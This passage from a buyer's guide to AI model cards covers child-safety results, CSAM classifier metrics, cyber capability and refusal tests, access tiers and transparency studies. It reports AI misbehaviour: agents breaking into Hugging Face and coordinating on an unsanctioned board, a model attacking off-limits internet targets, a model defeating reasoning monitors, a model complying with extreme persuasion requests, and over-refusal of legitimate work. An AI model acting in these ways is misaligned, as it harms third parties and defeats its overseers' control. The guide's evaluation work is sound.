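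The charity's own assistant might not have these protections. Suppose a 15-year-old asks it how to lose weight quickly before a school trip. If nothing in the conversation shows the user's age, the model may answer as it would for an adult, and OpenAI's scores for teenagers wouldn't apply. OpenAI doesn't explain in this part of the card how an API customer can tell the model that a user is 15. The charity should ask OpenAI, then test the answer by running a few conversations both with and without the user's age.

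OpenAI has kept the section on under-18s in later cards, including *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which makes it easier for a buyer to check each new model.

### Claude Fable 5 and the system prompt

Anthropic (2026) admits in its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that there is "room for improvement in some areas of child safety". It says that updates to claude.ai's *system prompt*, the app's standing instructions to the model, largely dealt with the problems.

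Fable 5 responded safely to single harmful requests every time, both in the app and through the API, but problems appeared in longer conversations. For the longer tests, Anthropic's policy experts describe an imaginary user's character, aims and tactics, and a Claude model plays that user.

| Appropriate throughout | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% (± 5%) | 96% (± 3%) |
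| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89% (± 3%) | 96% (± 2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% (± 3%) | 85% (± 4%) |

Fable 5 failed 12% of these conversations without a system prompt and 4% in the app, with the same weights in both cases. These are level 4 results, and a buyer can learn much more from them than from Google's pass, even though they are less flattering.

Anthropic also reports failures. When a user asked for the warning signs of grooming, as a worried parent might, the model identified the risk of misuse and added warnings, but it still gave examples of groomers' language in more detail than an earlier model had. In a few other cases, the model withheld sensitive content from its final answer but included it in the summary of its reasoning, which some services show to users.

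Anthropic says the claude.ai system prompt largely resolved these behaviours, but a buyer who uses the API doesn't get that prompt. If the charity's system prompt covers only housing law and a friendly tone, the 88% figure is a better guide than the 96%, though neither describes the charity's service exactly. Anthropic encourages API customers to write comparable instructions and to limit who sees the reasoning summaries if their users might include minors or people with bad intentions. A filter that checks only the final answer would miss anything in those summaries.

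Anthropic refers to the claude.ai prompt as public, so the charity could adapt the relevant passages, but it can't assume they would work equally well in a different prompt or with a different model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 7 points worse in the app than through the API, slightly more than the margins of error would explain, and Anthropic doesn't give a reason.

Some behaviours are also hard to correct with instructions. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the app's system prompt raised Fable 5's score from 58% to 96%. But Anthropic found that the prompt had less effect on the model's tendency to agree that self-harm is an effective way to cope, and is considering changes to the model's training to fix this.

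A staff member who shortens the prompt to save money could delete the child safety passage without noticing any difference in ordinary use. The charity should therefore keep a dated copy of the prompt and repeat its tests after every change. But small tests will detect only large differences. The charity would need about 180 conversations with each version of the prompt to reliably detect an improvement from 88% to 96%.

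The charity should focus its tests on situations its staff already understand. A parent might ask how to tell whether an adult is grooming their daughter, or a child might write that they are afraid to go home. That child needs a sympathetic reply and a way to reach a person who can help. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commissioned guidance on how AI systems should respond when someone discloses sexual abuse. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, published the guidance.

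### Why the evidence is thin

Possessing or creating CSAM is a crime in most countries, with few exceptions for research, so developers cannot test for it as they test for weapons. A developer who asked a "helpful-only" image generator for abuse material might commit a crime each time the model produced it. Runway, which makes AI video tools, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it tests its models "to the extent legally permissible".

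Testing whether a model refuses is easier than testing what it could produce, because a refusal contains nothing illegal. This helps explain why model cards report how often a model refuses but almost never what it could produce if it complied. Even a refusal test is risky for a model that can produce images, because a single failure may create illegal material. The risk is lower for models that produce only text, such as Fable 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, although some countries, including Canada, also ban certain written material.

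In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), to test whether models can generate abuse material. A buyer who reads that a model has passed authorised testing in Britain should ask who held the authorisation and whether the power was in force at the time. The child safety passages in the Gemini, Astra and Fable cards don't mention such testing.

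Developers also have a good reason to keep some details private. Offenders could use a list of the prompts that got past a model's safeguards, or a note that the model is weaker in a particular language. Anthropic's description of the grooming problem is a reasonable compromise because it explains the kind of failure without repeating what the model wrote.

This reason doesn't justify withholding everything. An offender learns almost nothing useful from a pass rate, a sample size or a margin of error, and Anthropic and OpenAI both publish pass rates. Google could do the same without publishing its prompts. Companies may also have other reasons for withholding information. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) name fear of criticism or legal liability as a major obstacle to openness in this field.

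### OpenAI's card for an image classifier

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that scores images by how likely they are to contain CSAM, so that human reviewers can start with the most likely cases. Unlike hash-matching, a classifier can find new images. OpenAI developed the tool with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organisation that receives reports of such material. This let OpenAI train and test the classifier on restricted data from past cases.

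OpenAI also published a model card for the classifier, which is unusual in this field. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the card covers the classifier's design, intended use, categories, data and known limitations. It also reports detailed results by the estimated age, race and sex of the people in the images.

The classifier's main signal correctly flagged 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images resemble those in real cases, abuse of Black children is considerably more likely to go unnoticed.

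Rodriguez and colleagues welcome the card because it reveals this gap. They argue that OpenAI should now investigate the cause and show improvement. They also warn against concluding that other classifiers are fairer, because their makers don't publish comparable results. One of the five authors, Margaret Mitchell, led the original proposal for model cards, which asked for this kind of breakdown.

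Their assessment is based on OpenAI's figures, and they didn't repeat the tests. It is an informed opinion on the card's usefulness, so it doesn't raise the results to level 5. The card also describes a separate detection tool, which isn't evidence of how GPT-6 Astra responds to a request for abuse material or to a frightened teenager.

### False alarms and missed images

A classifier can make two kinds of mistake. A *false positive* is a harmless image that it flags, such as a family photograph of a baby in the bath. A *false negative* is an abuse image that it misses. Two measures describe how common these mistakes are:

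precision = abuse images flagged ÷ all images flagged

recall = abuse images flagged ÷ all abuse images

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abuse images and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. A photo-sharing service runs it on a million uploads, of which 100 show abuse. The classifier catches 90 of these and misses 10, but it flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless images. Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 flagged images, or about 8%, show abuse.

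| | Photo service | Photo service, stricter setting | Hotline for reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images checked | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Abuse images among them | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Abuse images flagged | 90 | 70 | 900 |
| Abuse images missed | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Harmless images flagged | 1,000 | 100 | 9 |
| Precision | 8% | 41% | 99% |
| Recall | 90% | 70% | 90% |

The same classifier at the same setting is right about 99% of the images it flags at the hotline, where members of the public have already reported the images as suspicious. The only difference is the *base rate*, the share of abuse images among those it checks. A precision figure is therefore of little use without a description of the images the classifier checked.

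The photo service could require a higher score before it flags an image. In the example, this reduces the false alarms from 1,000 to 100, but the classifier misses 30 abuse images instead of 10. The right balance depends on what happens after a flag. If a trained person reviews each flagged image, false alarms take up reviewers' time and intrude somewhat on users' privacy. If the service closes accounts automatically, a false alarm could lock an innocent parent out of their account.

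OpenAI measured the precision of its abuse-detection tool on images from its own services. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reports that human reviewers confirmed 72% of the flagged images as new abuse material. The tool would probably be less precise on a service where such images are rarer.

News reports disagree about another figure. According to Business Standard, OpenAI found that the new classifier could cut the number of images requiring review by 48% while finding about as many abuse images as its existing system. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* says instead that the 48% reduction is in falsely flagged images.

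Business Standard's version is more likely to be right, because both outlets also report that images flagged by the new tool are about twice as likely to show abuse. If the old system flagged 100 images and the new one flags 52 with the same number of abuse images among them, precision rises by a factor of 1.9. If only the false alarms had fallen by 48%, a precision of 72% now would mean about 57% before, which is much less than a doubling. In either version, the new system finds as many abuse images as the old one, but readers still don't know how many both systems miss.

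The charity probably couldn't use the classifier even if its website let tenants upload photographs of damp walls and broken boilers. OpenAI offers it free to vetted organisations, and UA.News reports that individual developers without training in reviewing such material won't get access. OpenAI's developer guide, *Build with child safety in mind*, lists alternatives, including an IWF hash-matching service that needs little technical expertise and is open to eligible small businesses and startups. The charity would have to ask whether it qualifies and decide before launch who deals with a match and where to report it, so that staff don't open, copy or forward an illegal image while trying to help.

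## Cyber misuse

The cybersecurity part of a model card is mostly about the danger that someone could use the model to break into other people's computers. The housing charity may turn to it for a different reason, to find out whether anyone could break into its assistant, which will handle tenants' names, addresses and rent arrears.

### Four meanings of cyber safety

| | What a buyer would ask | Where OpenAI covers it in the GPT-6 Astra card |
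|---|---|---|
| Skill at attacks | How much could the model do for an attacker? | "Cybersecurity Capabilities" |
| Willingness to help attackers | Would it agree to help? | "Jailbreaks", and the cyber parts of "Safeguards" |
| Resistance to prompt injection | Could hidden instructions turn it against its own user? | "Prompt Injection" |
| Security of the developer's own computers | Could a thief steal the model or customers' data? | "Security Controls" |

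A card's cyber section usually covers the model's skill at attacks, its willingness to help with them, or both. Meta's paragraph on cyber attacks in the Llama 4 card covers only skill. Anthropic groups willingness with prompt injection under "agentic safety" in its card for Claude Opus 5 and its summary of Claude Haiku 5.5. The Haiku summary doesn't rate the model's skill at attacks. OpenAI covers its own security in two paragraphs, which list measures such as access controls, network isolation and monitoring but give no test results.

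A model may refuse every request for malicious software but still obey an instruction hidden in a tenant's email, or the reverse. Neither refusing such requests nor ignoring hidden instructions protects against a thief who breaks into the developer's computers, because the thief doesn't need the model's help.

The safety of the charity's own data depends mainly on the model's resistance to prompt injection and on the security of whoever hosts it. The model's skill at cyberattacks and its willingness to help with them matter more to the people an attacker might target. But these could still cause trouble for the charity if a stranger used its public assistant to get free access to a powerful model. OpenAI may restrict, suspend or ban accounts that show signs of cyber misuse. It lets API customers attach a "safety identifier" to each end user's traffic, so that it can act against one user without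 affecting the others. The charity should set this up before launch.

### What capability tests measure

Tests of skill roughly follow the stages of an attack. In the simplest kind, the tester gives the model a program and asks it to find security flaws. SEC-bench Pro, for example, contains 183 confirmed flaws in the software that browsers use to run code from web pages.

In another kind of task, the tester describes a known flaw and asks for an *exploit*, working code that uses the flaw. ExploitGym has 869 tasks like this. The model has to run its own code on the target to retrieve a secret string, and an AI judge checks that it used the intended flaw. The model gets no credit for partial progress.

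The longest tests require a model to carry out many steps of an attack, for example in a simulated company network, and to recover when a step fails. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for hacking ability, ran Astra on ten long tasks. OpenAI reports that Astra completed nine of them at least once, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that Astra's average success rate was 59%. A buyer who saw only "nine out of ten" would overestimate the model's reliability.

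Scoring rules differ in other ways too. ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws. A model gets partial credit for progress towards an exploit, and its score combines what it achieved over five attempts. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested.

OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated this result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that one to succeed. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two *zero-days*, which are flaws that nobody has reported and that the software's maintainers have had no time to fix. Finding a zero-day is strong evidence of skill, because the model can't have memorised the answer.

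The same skill is useful for defence, because attackers and defenders both have to find flaws, and defenders often need proof that someone could exploit a flaw before deciding what to fix first. After its own tests, OpenAI asked Astra to write reports and patches for the flaws the model had found, and passed them on to the maintainers. A high capability score is therefore an advantage to a buyer who wants a model to check the buyer's own software. The score alone doesn't show how many people will use the model for attacks, which depends more on the safeguards and on who has access.

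### OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's release, explains why the company gave Astra its Critical rating, which covers cybersecurity only. A model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find zero-day flaws of every severity and write working exploits for them, in many well-protected critical systems, without human help
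- it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's strongest evidence comes from tests on real software in a laboratory. Experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, but no ideas or advice. Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and produced a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the browser's usual protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

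Irregular's results are a little weaker. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its attacks used zero-day flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened systems, but the laboratory tests OpenAI describes in detail cover two, so the rating involves some extrapolation. This is sensible, because wrongly rating a model as Critical leads to unnecessary restrictions, while wrongly rating it below Critical could give anyone with an account access to dangerous skills.

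Before release, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, encrypted stored copies of the model, and began monitoring every internal use in which the model could operate tools. For the public release, it trained the model to refuse more harmful requests and added monitors that can block an answer. OpenAI applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky, restricting many requests that other users can make. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, with wider access for defenders to follow.

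OpenAI also had to guard against Astra attacking systems without being asked. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI then tested whether it would attack a forbidden target planted next to a very difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

In simulated hacking exercises run by Britain's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets on the internet in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade it more explicitly. Astra often identified the exercise as a likely simulation, so it might behave differently in real use. Still, a buyer who gives an agent access to tools should write down what is off limits.

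These safeguards can also interrupt ordinary work. OpenAI warns that they may slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running agent tasks and some with no obvious connection to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops. If the charity had Astra sort a year of repair requests overnight, its staff might find the job unfinished in the morning. They should plan for that, or consider GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper models in the family. OpenAI rates both as High for cybersecurity and gives them the safeguards it designed for the previous generation.

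### How often models refuse

Anthropic tested whether Claude Haiku 5.5 would carry out 61 cyber-related requests that break Anthropic's usage policy, such as writing malicious software, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as testing a website for weaknesses. It ran each request ten times. The model worked as a coding agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products.

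| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful requests | 66.6% of runs | 84.3% of runs |
| Helped with permitted requests | 88.7% of runs | 98.9% of runs |

The new model improved on both measures, which is harder than improving on one. A developer can raise the refusal rate for malicious requests simply by making a model refuse more requests overall, including legitimate ones. That seems to have happened with Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic reports that it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

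Haiku 5.5 failed to refuse in 15.7% of the harmful runs. Anthropic's summary doesn't give results for each request, so a buyer can't tell whether the model is closer to one that always helps with about ten of the 61 requests and never with the others, or one that helps with any request about one time in six. In the second case, an attacker who was refused could ask again, and would have an 82% chance of getting help at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.843¹⁰).

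The repetition also affects the margin of error, which would be about 3 points in either direction if all 610 runs were independent. If the model always gave the same answer to the same request, there would be only 61 independent results, and the margin would be about 9 points. The improvement from Haiku 4.5 is convincing in either case, but the differences between Haiku 5.5 and the larger Claude models are not. Anthropic reports 81.0% for Claude Opus 5.5, 85.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 88.5% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

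OpenAI's best-known figure comes from its fixed set of jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreaks in the set (95% confidence interval: 88.4% to 94.4%), and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% (53.9% to 64.1%). The intervals are far apart, so chance doesn't explain the improvement. But the set is somewhat biased against older models, so the gap probably exaggerates the improvement.

Astra's cyber score is its lowest in the five categories of this test. In the others, which cover biology and violence, it refused between 94.7% and 98.3% of the jailbreaks. Over-refusal is also worth checking. Among the cheaper GPT-6 models, Luna refused 87.5% of the cyber jailbreaks and the more capable Sol only 79.8%, but OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a general tendency to refuse, even when requests are legitimate.

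### Why 84.3% and 91.5% don't rank the developers

The Astra and Haiku 5.5 model cards report scores from tests with little in common, so Astra's lead of about seven points does not show that it is safer.

| | Claude Haiku 5.5, 84.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 91.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 61 requests that break Anthropic's policy, ten runs each | A fixed set of jailbreaks |
| Origin of the difficulty | The request itself | Wording designed to get past refusals |
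| Setting | A coding agent in Claude Code | The model alone |
| Product safeguards | Off | Off |
| Who defines "harmful" | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Matching test of permitted requests | Yes, 98.9% | None in the same test |

Some of these differences probably favour Haiku 5.5, since a request disguised as innocent is usually harder to refuse than a plain one. Others favour Astra, which OpenAI had trained against automated attackers. Nobody can work out from the cards how large these effects are, and either model could score better if the companies exchanged tests.

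Even a fair ranking by refusals wouldn't show which model is more dangerous, because a failure to refuse helps an attacker more when the model can find zero-day flaws by itself, as Astra can.

Neither score includes the product's filters. OpenAI tested the full system separately by trying old jailbreaks and searching for new ones. The old ones no longer produced working exploits on ExploitBench. The search found new jailbreaks that got the system to help write exploits, and OpenAI says it added protections against them. Four outside companies also looked for jailbreaks, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI describes them in words, which is level 2 on the evidence scale. The new jailbreaks are also a good reason to expect more.

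### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and promised to publish its weights by November 4. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training.

As that training grew, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general data for *mid-training*, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

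Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without removing the security material. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system, with the usual protections switched on. The version that kept the material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the older Kimi K3 solved 33%.

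The headline is true of the two versions of K3.1 Pro, but the new model is far better at hacking than the old one. A buyer who read only the headline might expect the opposite. On this test, the extra training added 57.5 points, and removing the data reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

An attacker could also make up much of the loss by trying again. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 81% within three attempts would mean about 43% per attempt. A fourth attempt would then raise the released model's success rate to 89%, and a fifth to 94%. The real gain is probably smaller because some tasks are harder than others, but someone who runs the model on their own machine can repeat a task as often as they like.

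That freedom makes the training data matter more for an open-weight model, because a skill the model never learned is missing from every copy. A company that hosts its own model can leave dangerous skills in place and rely on filters, account checks and monitoring to limit their use. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* points out that a developer has much less power to restrict access, watch for misuse or update safeguards once people have downloaded the files. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* adds that anyone with the weights can change or remove the filters. A buyer can also choose not to install them.

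Moonshot's 81% applies to K3.1 Pro as downloaded, before anyone trains it further. Information about known software flaws is easy to find because defenders need it, so further training might restore some of what the developer left out, as with Evo 2. A stronger test of Moonshot's method would measure how much extra training it takes to bring the model back to 90.5%.

Maier reports that Moonshot defends the release by arguing that open weights should not extend the "absolute frontier" of cyber skill, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This standard is reasonable, but it leaves out the difference in access. NIST, the American standards institute, found that Kimi K3 already outperformed GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June 2026. K3.1 Pro is much stronger than K3, so publishing its weights probably raises the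 level of attack skill that anyone can download and run without supervision.

Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, especially those with old software that nobody has checked for years. The charity's tenancy database may well be such software. The charity's IT contractor could run K3.1 Pro on a private machine to look for flaws, without sending the code to another company or applying for permission.

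Moonshot's figures are level 3 on the evidence scale. They are more useful than most numbers at that level because they show the effect of a safeguard, and other developers could publish the same comparison.

### Which access tier the results describe

Developers of closed models can give different customers different safeguards for the same model, which is called *tiered access*. Most customers get the standard tier, which blocks much of the work that could help an attacker. Customers who prove who they are and what they do can apply for a tier with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's programme for security work is Trusted Access for Cyber, and the tier OpenAI describes in the Astra card is Daybreak Blue.

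The tier makes a large difference on some tasks. The table shows how often each model completed two kinds of legitimate security work in OpenAI's tests.

| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Proving that a flaw is exploitable, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 90% |
| Proving that a flaw is exploitable, GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attack with permission, GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 66% |
| Simulating an attack with permission, GPT-6 Astra | 7.4% | 76.9% |

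With standard access, Astra was slightly less useful for this work than the older, weaker model. Buyers can easily miss this because the exploit results in *Path to Astra* reflect Daybreak Blue access, not the default settings, as OpenAI notes. A small security firm could read about Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, buy a standard subscription, and find that the model declined nearly every request to confirm a flaw.

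Daybreak Blue leaves some limits in place. On a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, many of them outside the programme's purpose, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with this access. OpenAI also keeps monitoring these customers, since a thief could take over a trusted account. Each member of an approved team must turn on extra account security, and anyone who doesn't gets standard access, so two colleagues at the same firm could get different answers to the same question.

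Claude Fable 5.1 is Anthropic's standard tier, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is the less restricted one. The 88.5% refusal rate for Mythos 5.1 comes from a test without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products. A Fable customer should expect a higher rate, perhaps including refusals of some legitimate work.

Before relying on a card, a security firm should ask the developer which tier each result describes, whether the firm qualifies for it, how long approval takes, and whether the firm's cloud host offers the same tier. It should then repeat a few past jobs, with the clients' permission, on the account its staff will use. The charity doesn't need a special tier to answer questions about rent. If it hires a firm to test its website, though, it could ask which model and tier the testers use, because a flaw may go unfixed if the model refuses to check for it.

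## Who writes the card and who checks it

Most published safety figures for a language model come from the company that sells it. OpenAI chose the jailbreaks for testing GPT-6 Astra, ran the tests, set the grading rules and decided which results to publish. A buyer who relies on such figures needs to know what deters the developer from misleading buyers and who could contradict its claims.

### Reasons to trust a developer's own card

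A model card is public and dated, so a developer can't easily deny later what it wrote. Specific claims also carry a risk for the company because outsiders can test them, which they can't do with a promise to "take safety seriously". If a developer writes that its model refuses 99% of harmful requests, for example, anyone with an account can try a few hundred and publish a different figure.

Developers also know things that outsiders don't. They can test a model before they train it to refuse, look at how customers use it, and search the training data for test questions.

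Many cards contain unflattering results. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 failed 12% of long child safety conversations without a system prompt. xAI admits in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) that it did not evaluate the model's radiological or nuclear capabilities, which is more useful to a reader than saying nothing about them. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon in thezvi, concludes that the model is much more aware of being tested than earlier models, and can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive to.

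Admissions like these are usually the most reliable statements in a card, because a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product. They are less reliable when they also advertise the product. For example, xAI writes that Grok 4's biology capabilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines", which warns regulators of a risk but also appeals to biotech companies.

### Reasons for doubt

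The developer chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, and that choice can mislead even if every number is correct. Suppose a new model is exactly as safe as the old one, and the developer compares them on 20 independent tests. On each test, there is a 2.5% chance that luck alone will make the new model look significantly better. The chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. If the card includes that test and leaves out some of the others, readers will see an improvement that didn't happen. This can happen without bad faith, since a team will naturally want to write about the test that "worked".

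Developers also choose what to leave out, and sometimes give a reason. Google declined to name its largest public datasets to Stanford CRFM, saying that detailed reporting "can bring security vulnerabilities". That may well be true, but withholding the names could also help Google avoid copyright claims, and outsiders can't tell which consideration mattered more.

The developer also chooses when to publish the card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". The card came out in mid-April, too late to help anyone who had already chosen the model. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*,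 quoted an expert in AI governance who called the card "meager".

### Two comparison models for Gemini 4 Argon

In his review of the Argon report, Mowshowitz complains that Google chose its comparisons selectively. Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, which he says ensured that Argon always won. He considers sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, the clearest of several cases.

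Either of the older models would be a fair comparison unless the choice between them depends on the result, as these invented failure rates show.

| | Older large model | Older small model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters the user | 12% | 6% | 9% |
| Follows hidden instructions | 2% | 8% | 4% |

The new model falls between the small and large models on both tests, but a reader needs all three columns to see this. The developer could truthfully write that the new model flatters users a quarter less than the large model and follows hidden instructions half as often as the small one, or that it flatters users 50% more than the small model and follows hidden instructions twice as often as the large one.

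Google may have had an innocent reason for switching comparison models, such as missing scores for one of the older models. Whatever the reason, a buyer only needs to check whether the comparison model stays the same from one table to the next and, if it doesn't, ask the developer for the missing scores. Google DeepMind followed a better practice for Gemini 3.7 Flash by comparing it with the previous Flash model and warning that the scores came only from automated tests, though the card omits the underlying failure rates.

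Mowshowitz found Argon relatively well behaved on everyday measures and rated its resistance to prompt injection as world class, so the complaint also doesn't mean that the model is unsafe.

### Three studies of what developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The researchers asked 23 companies to submit reports on their main model, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, they collected public information themselves, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by an average of almost 10 points.

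The average final score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. The drop is weaker evidence of growing secrecy than it seems, because the researchers had rewritten most of the test. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the other 36 were altered, split or merged versions of old ones. Many became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point with almost any clear description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. The group of companies also changed, with Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI scored for the first time.

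Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

The differences between companies in the same year are easier to interpret. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14, so commercial pressure doesn't force every developer to be secretive. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so buyers can't rule out contamination. No company published enough for outsiders to repeat its safeguard tests, either.

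A buyer shouldn't treat the total as a safety score. Only ten of the 100 indicators are in the groups on the model's risks and mitigations. Others cover matters such as water use, data workers' pay and the company's organisation chart.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) focused more on safety. It first examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing needs and evaluation metrics, while about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone.

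They then scored 50 models automatically, at a total cost of less than $3. Their software searched the web for public documentation on each item in a list, such as jailbreaks or child safety. Three language models then labelled each item as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, by majority vote. The researchers gave the most weight to safety evaluations (25% of the total) and critical risks (20%).

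Mamirov and colleagues found large gaps in the documentation of child safety tests, for which the models lost a combined 116 points. Each model could earn four points on that item, so if all 50 were eligible, they lost 58% of the available points. The figure for deceptive behaviour was 74%.

The paper doesn't report how often people would agree with the three language models' labels. It also describes a framework of 23 subsections, but the scoring table lists 36. These weaknesses matter little for the broad finding that safety documentation is patchy, but they are a good reason not to rank two companies on a difference of a few points.

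The most recent of these studies is an experiment by the newsletter Free Systems. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards and tried to fit the most useful parts onto something the size of a Pokémon card. The collection and its supporting material came to about 476,000 words, which would take about 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The system cards averaged 30,700 words, or about two hours each.

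Campsie and colleagues say that reading all the documents wouldn't produce a fair comparison, because some developers report dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful. They didn't score the documents.

### Why xAI scored both 14 and about 80%

xAI tied for last place in the Transparency Index but was among the leaders in the Atlas, with about 80%. Both results can be correct, because the researchers measured different things.

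First, the two papers looked at different models. Wan and colleagues based xAI's score on Grok 3, its main model in May 2025. The Atlas came out in December, after xAI had published cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1, and reviewed the Grok 4.1 card.

The Index and the Atlas also measure different things. The Index has 34 indicators on the resources that go into a model, such as data, computing power and labour, and xAI scored on at most three of them. In the Atlas, training data counts for 13% of the total, while safety evaluations, critical risks and mitigations together count for 49%. Mamirov and colleagues say the Grok 4.1 card concentrates on refusals, attacks and dual-use risks, so their weights suit it.

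The Index and the Atlas also used different standards for awarding points. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), for a later model, attributes the pretraining data to public sources, third parties and xAI itself. That sentence would earn no points on the Index's question about the five largest public datasets. The Atlas gives some credit for superficial statements, though less than for detailed ones.

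Even so, 80% seems generous. Campsie and colleagues write that Grok 4.6, a 2026 model, was the first Grok with an extensive model card. The Atlas software may have given xAI credit for information scattered across blog posts and other pages, or the language models' scores may have been too high.

Neither study checked whether the companies' statements were true, so a developer could earn full marks for documentation by describing a weak test in great detail. Mamirov and colleagues credit Gemini 3 Pro's card with detailed sections on safety evaluation, but when FAR.AI asked the model to persuade people of harmful things, including mass murder and torture, it complied with almost every request. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with 35% of requests, and that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed below 10%. The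 test measured whether a model would attempt the persuasion, not whether anyone would be convinced. Still, a buyer would want to know about a change that large, and the comparison came from FAR.AI rather than the developer.

### What outside testers add

Outside testers are useful mainly because they can test for failures that the developer hasn't thought of. Government institutes can bring specialist knowledge of weapons and hacking, some of it classified. METR specialises in what models can do when they work on their own. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

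Several developers use tests from Gray Swan, such as its prompt-injection benchmark. A score on an outside test isn't always independent, because a developer that runs the test itself still decides how to set up the model and whether to publish the result.

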